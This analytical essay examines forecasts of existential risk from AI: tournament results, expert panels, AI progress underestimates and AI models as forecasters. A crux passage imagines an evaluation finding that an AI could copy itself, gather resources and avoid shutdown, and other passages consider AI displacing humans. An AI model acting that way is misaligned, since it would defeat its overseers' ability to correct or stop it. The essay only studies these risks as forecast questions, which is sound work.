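The result rules out a strong link between skill at short-range forecasting and worry about existential risk, but perhaps not a modest one. Even if all 169 participants answered enough questions to be scored, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.15. With only 38 questions, luck also affects the scores. If skill accounted for only 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would show up as about 0.16, close to the margin of error.

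In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but people who were more accurate about real events did not. Among the top fifth by reciprocal score, which measures skill at predicting others' forecasts, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though that fifth contained only five AI experts. These results would be a reason to trust the low figures if reciprocal scores identified the best judges of the distant future, but the lack of a similar pattern for accuracy about real events weakens that argument.

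Hadshar suggests a more ordinary explanation for the superforecasters' high reciprocal scores: they may have benefited from belonging to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, but no better at predicting what experts would say.

### A closer debate between sceptics and the worried

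The institute also ran a smaller debate that addressed some of the complaints about the tournament. Twenty-two people discussed only AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023, on video calls as well as in writing. Eleven were sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

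The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, including unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

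The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement, including that participants had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. The evidence was moderately against this explanation. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This also makes fatigue and slow comment threads less convincing as explanations for the disagreement in the tournament. However, the project chose people because they disagreed so strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

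Another possibility was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to find a "crux", an event by 2030 that would bring them closer together once they knew whether it had happened. The participants considered dozens, and one of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

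The gain is so small partly because people's expectations have to be consistent. Take a participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. As with the asteroid estimates, participants expect no change on average in their own estimate, so each side can expect the gap to narrow only if it expects the other side to move.

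On the METR question, for example, the sceptics gave such a demonstration of danger about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If it does not happen, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%. The worried participants, however, would find several years without one somewhat reassuring.

The researchers also asked people how they would react to each event separately. Several surprises in the same direction might change someone's mind far more than any single one, and people may be poor at predicting how they will react to news. The 5% is therefore only a prediction of how forecasters will react, and it could easily be too low.

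There was stronger evidence that the two groups disagreed about the longer term. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

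Many of the sceptics were therefore not confident that AI would turn out well. They thought a disaster would take much longer, would probably fall short of extinction, or both. Because the question about the next thousand years changed both the period and the range of outcomes, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from each change.

The remaining explanation, a difference in general outlook, is hard to measure, but the discussions supported it. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see real AI systems doing dangerous things. The conjunction fallacy suggests that a long argument may be less probable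 than it sounds. But waiting for demonstrations works badly for a danger that might give no clear warning.

One result suggests that forecasters' views depend partly on those of their peers. For both groups, a change of mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative events. Following peers is sensible if they have noticed something important, but it is also how information cascades work. If everyone in a community waits for the others to change their minds, the community may react late and all at once.

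Not all the sceptics concluded that governments should do less. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy would be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. That can't be true of every policy, since a measure with serious drawbacks might be worthwhile at 25% but not at 1%. But the two sides may have little to disagree about when precautions have few drawbacks.

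### Why survival cannot settle the disagreement

Surviving a century would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters were right. Suppose their 0.38% and the experts' 3% were chances of extinction from AI in any given century, though the forecasts actually covered about 78 years. Survival would have a probability of 0.9962 on the superforecasters' view and 0.97 on the experts', so it would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely would end the century 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' view.

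After *n* independent centuries, the odds are 1.027 multiplied by itself *n* times. For survival to favour the lower figure by twenty to one, *n* must be

ln 20 / ln(0.9962/0.97) ≈ 112

This would take over 11,000 years, longer than people have kept written records. The calculation also assumes that each century is an independent test with the same level of risk, which neither group believes. Humanity may develop very powerful AI only once, and a thousand years without a catastrophe afterwards would be weak evidence about how dangerous that moment had been.

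Wider disagreements need less time, but still far too much:

| Disagreement | Centuries without the event needed for odds of twenty to one |
|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, 0.38% or 3% | About 112 |
| Extinction from any cause, 1% or 6% | About 58 |
| Global catastrophe from any cause, 9% or 20% | About 23 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, 0.12% or 20% | About 14 |

Human extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts' 3% forecast over the superforecasters' 0.38% by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to use it. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could check the forecasts, but one such event would favour the experts' 20% over the superforecasters' 9% by only about two to one.

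The truth also may not lie between the two groups' estimates. People may be unable to tell 1% from one in a million when they have no experience of such events, in which case both groups' estimates could be far too high. The public's estimates depended heavily on how the institute asked. When it later removed the smallest of the familiar risks listed for comparison, several people chose whichever was now the lowest. They may have meant only "very unlikely", not a particular number. When Karger spoke about this in 2024, nobody had tried the same experiment on superforecasters or experts.

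Researchers can at least study how well people handle small probabilities when the answers are known. Karger tried this on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first put a person's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison improved this estimate, but a badly chosen one could anchor people to a misleading number. The institute has been running experiments to find out which happens more often.

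Forecasters can estimate the risk of death by lightning from a steady record of past deaths, but they have no such record for extinction. Karger suggests working up to the harder questions gradually, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill someone fifty years from now, when buildings, medicine and the weather may all have changed. Forecasters could still start from last year's deaths, but they would also have to judge how well past deaths predict future ones.

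The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one. Either answer would be evidence about the speed of AI progress, but the two groups disagreed much less about that than about whether people would survive AI.

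## Whether more and different forecasters remove shared errors

The experts in the 2022 tournament came disproportionately from the effective altruism movement, so one community's outlook may have raised their estimates. A larger panel drawn from more professions should dilute that kind of error, but not one that economists, computer scientists and superforecasters all make. Since 2025, researchers have surveyed hundreds of other experts, and AI systems have learned to forecast about as well as skilled people, which provides some evidence on how much variety helps.

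### A panel of 339 experts

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey, in June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 40% are computer scientists, 35% work on policy, and the rest are from industry or economics. The institute sought people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and senior technical staff at AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions.

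In the first three surveys, forecasts barely differed between professions, as they should have if each profession had its own bias. The superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts too. Individuals still disagreed a great deal. Differences between people accounted for 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%. But this disagreement had little to do with profession, so adding economists to a panel of computer scientists would hardly have moved its median.

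In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figures were 4.2% and 10%. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and experts as a whole put the chance of any catastrophe by then at 20%. The panel's estimates for 2100 are much closer to those of the tournament's superforecasters, who gave about 2% for AI and 9% for any cause.

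Because these are mostly different people, the lower figures suggest that part of the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters came from which experts took part. They don't show that experts have changed their minds. Four years of news about AI may also have affected the figures, but most of it was about faster progress, which the panel thinks makes a catastrophe more likely.

### How the definition of catastrophe changes the answer

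Another large panel seems far more worried. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method described earlier. The researchers divided the risks of AI into 24 kinds, including fraud, loss of privacy, and cyberattacks and weapons. The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, if companies and governments took no new precautions, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds. With cost-effective precautions, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five kinds and above 5% for all 24.

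The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%, but its threshold for a catastrophe was much higher than the MIT study's. The panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. The MIT study counted any harm that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion), or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

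The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031.

| Who estimated | What counts | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal panel, by 2030 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 0.3% |
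| Longitudinal panel, by 2031 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | About 15% |
| MIT panel, by 2030 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |

Lowering the threshold therefore raised the same panel's estimate about fiftyfold, more than the roughly 33-fold difference between 0.3% and 10%. The definition could explain the whole gap for any one kind of risk, but it may not for the 18 kinds together. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The combined chance should be lower than that because many of the kinds overlap. A cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. But unless they overlap almost completely, the MIT panel is still the more worried of the two.

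Two other differences push the MIT figures up. Many of the experts work on AI risk or safety, and the researchers reported means, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% but the median is 1%.

According to MIT, most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That may be right for harms of the size the study covered. But an official who read the figure as a 10% chance of a tenth of humanity dying would have badly misunderstood the experts.

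### Everyone underestimated AI progress

Nobody can yet check either panel's estimates of catastrophe, but many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the longitudinal panel in August 2025, scored them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the public and the superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

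| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, problems that might take a doctoral student days | By 2030, experts expected a score of 75% and the public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | All three groups typically expected well under 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by how long people take | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
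| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The same advances in AI affected every forecast in the table, so the five errors are closer to one large error than to five separate ones. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and had argued since early 2025 that AI might advance very fast. But he counts some of his own forecasts among the failures. He also reports that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have had a large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

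Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests why so many people erred in the same direction. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. People of any profession who looked at the same charts and sensibly hedged this way would have made the same error.

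He also misread how test scores rise. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score rather than add to it. A forecaster who sees a score double from 2% to 4% in six months and expects 6% after another six will be too low if it doubles again to 8%.

The leaders of AI companies, who have an obvious interest in exaggerating, were among the most accurate. They were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. They may have done better because they could see models that outsiders had not tested. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, also came close, with progress running at 70–90% of the speed it described. This is weaker evidence that such forecasters have special skill, because when forecasts differ widely, one of the extreme ones will often be nearly right.

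Much larger crowds can share errors too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### The Riemann hypothesis

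In August and September 2025, the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

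On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI had helped find the proof, and a computer had checked every step. OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September.

The panel's 10% for 2027 may still turn out to be a good forecast. The question depends on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and five specialists must then judge how much AI contributed. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute responded to the proof in early December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic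 but withholds $1 million* (2026), it said that a computer check alone does not satisfy the rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, had anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he gave 2027 a 2% chance because of the two-year wait, but gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His forecasts depended on what a committee would do as well as on the technology. If the question resolves as yes by 2030, his Brier score for that date will be 0.36 and the median expert's will be 0.64.

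The question's resolution criteria make the panel's forecast hard to use, because a forecaster who expected AI to fail could give the same number as one who expected the institute to be slow. Anyone who took "10% by 2027" as an estimate of how soon AI could do historic mathematics would have been badly misled, even if the question resolves as no.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, some 28 years too late. With so many respondents, individual errors should largely have cancelled out, so most of the error must have been shared. A smaller group of 17 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did better but was still late. Their median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium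 Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though the question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

The panel's written reasons show that its members relied heavily on the same few pieces of evidence. Those with high forecasts often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts stressed that mathematicians had solved only one problem in 25 years, or doubted that existing kinds of AI could produce deep new ideas. Mayland called Hassabis's remark the biggest influence on his forecast. Adding 300 people who have read the same interview does little to improve a judgement that depends on whether to believe one man.

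### Whether faster progress means more risk

If the panel underestimated AI progress, it may have underestimated the danger too. Its own forecasts give some idea of how much, because the 2026 survey asked experts to estimate the risk if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and if it instead matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
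|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In 2025, the panel gave slow progress an average weight of 28% and rapid progress 23%, leaving 49% for a moderate path. If the risk by 2100 on the moderate path is about 4.4%, these weights reproduce the panel's overall estimate of 5%. If the experts now raised the weight on rapid progress to 60% and cut moderate progress to 30% and slow progress to 10%, their estimate would rise to 7.5%, or to 10% if they were certain of rapid progress.

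The weights are rough. The 2025 question was about what panel members would say in 2030 about the progress made by then, which is not the same as the chance of each scenario. The institute corrected its description of the answers after readers pointed this out. Also, no one person held all these median views. But the calculation shows that, by the panel's own estimates, an error about the speed of progress could at most double the estimate of risk by 2100. A larger correction would require a different view of what happens once very capable AI exists, which was also the main source of disagreement in 2022.

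The panel's estimates of risk could also be wrong, but its record doesn't show in which direction. Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but were about right on how little it would change jobs and economic growth so far. If catastrophes depend on widespread adoption, as economic growth does, the estimates of risk may hold up better than the forecasts of test scores. But a single group with access to a dangerous model might be able to cause a catastrophe without anyone else adopting it.

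Forecasters who were optimistic about the risk and those who were pessimistic agreed that faster progress raises it, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some of them expected a smaller disaster to provoke protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Governments can certainly act fast. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. (This did not count, because the company had already released them.)

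### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system has no career to protect and can forecast hundreds of outcomes without getting tired. It might also make different mistakes from people, which would make it useful on a panel. By mid-2026, the best systems were accurate enough to seriously consider adding them.

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts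 from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from markets and websites.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' results date from 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The earlier tournaments showed that superforecasters do better in teams. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 results age, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

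Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems are copying market prices. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the results of 527 entrants. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price, and none reliably scored better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

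People and machines may be equally accurate partly because both stay close to the same market price, which makes parity less impressive for both. This also limits what we can infer from parity about existential risk. A market can't provide a useful price for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a winning bet.

Other contests support the claim that AI systems have caught up on ordinary questions. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, and de Neufville, then working with an AI forecasting company, had changed his mind. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) agrees that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and thinks the next task is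 to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question.

### A team of ten and a team of 274

Metaculus also compares teams of AI forecasters, or bots, with ten professional forecasters. The score is zero if the two sides do equally well and negative if the bots do worse. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, and the difference from zero could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

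A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the bot team's score two years earlier. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten.

The size of this drop is surprising if the bots' errors were independent. Suppose a team's forecast is the plain average of its members' forecasts, and each of the ten best has an error variance of σ². Their average then has a variance of σ²/10. If each of the other 264 has a variance of *k*σ², the average of all 274 has a variance of

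(10 + 264*k*)σ² / 274²

This is smaller than σ²/10 as long as *k* is below about 28, so including the weaker bots would help even if their typical errors were five times as large as those of the best ten. In fact, including them did a lot of harm, which suggests that many of them were wrong in the same direction. They might, for example, have been too timid. If ten bots correctly give an event 80% and 264 give it 60%, the average is 61%.

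A group can leave out its weaker members only if it knows who they are. A forecasting site can learn this within months, but a panel on existential risk cannot.

### Four models on the risk of catastrophe

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI forecasts of catastrophic risk. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the unweighted median of four models' forecasts. The models are among the highest scorers on a general index of AI ability, and each comes from a different model family. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web for itself, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute collects new forecasts every week.

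| Chance of a global catastrophe | AI models, September 2026 | Panel experts, mid-2026 | Tournament experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% | – |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 12% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% | – |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% | 20% |

The models' estimates are two to three times the panel's and very close to those of the 2022 experts. With only two figures to compare, the match could easily be a coincidence, but the tournament's results may also have been in the models' training data or turned up in their online searches. If so, the models are partly repeating an old human estimate, and their agreement with it adds little evidence.

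The four models are less varied than they look. When the project started, two came from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). All four had learned from much of the same public text and could search the same web. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the four models would be about as accurate as 1.4 independent ones, by the formula given earlier.

The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, however, ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the middle two estimates must average 6%, and neither can be below about 4.5%. One of those two came from Anthropic's other model, so two models from the same company differed by a factor of at least three.

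Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, looked for shared errors in many models' answers to 27,842 test questions. The models tended to fail on the same questions, but most of this tendency disappeared once Zinner adjusted for question difficulty. The models that failed together were not usually from the same company. Zinner therefore warns against counting each company in a group as an independent opinion.

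That is only partly reassuring for forecasts of catastrophe. Models can still fail together because a question is hard, and the risk of extinction is very hard to forecast. A test like Zinner's also needs questions with known answers.

### What happens when models deliberate

In the Automated AI Risk Outlook, the models do not receive one another's forecasts. Sharing them might help, as it does for teams of people. Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, using 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three models forecast each question separately, then forecast again after receiving one another's forecasts and reasons. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others of three copies of one of these. Members of a group received either the same background information or different parts of it.

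The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the group gave to what happened. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
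| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation improved the mixed groups' forecasts by about 4%, while the copies' forecasts got slightly worse. The gain is small, equivalent to assigning a probability of 61.8% instead of 60.6% to the actual outcome of every question. It is also uncertain, because even the lowest p-value would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the four tests.

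Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model make correlated errors, so reading one another's reasoning gives them no new perspective. The scores from before deliberation fit this. With the same information, the median of three different models scored 0.501, better than the 0.525 for three copies. Choosing different models therefore helped about as much as letting them deliberate.

The experiment could not show whether models forecast better by pooling facts, as people with different information sometimes do. The background information made no significant difference to accuracy even when a model had all of it, so the models had little useful information to share. They also had only one round to revise their forecasts.

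Researchers can control what an AI forecaster reads far more closely than what a human expert has read. The Forecasting Research Institute could run the same four models with and without access to earlier surveys of catastrophic risk, and see whether the estimate of 12.3% changes. This would measure how much the models rely on surveys they find online, but not the effect of what they already learned about those surveys in training. Measuring that would require training a model without the surveys.
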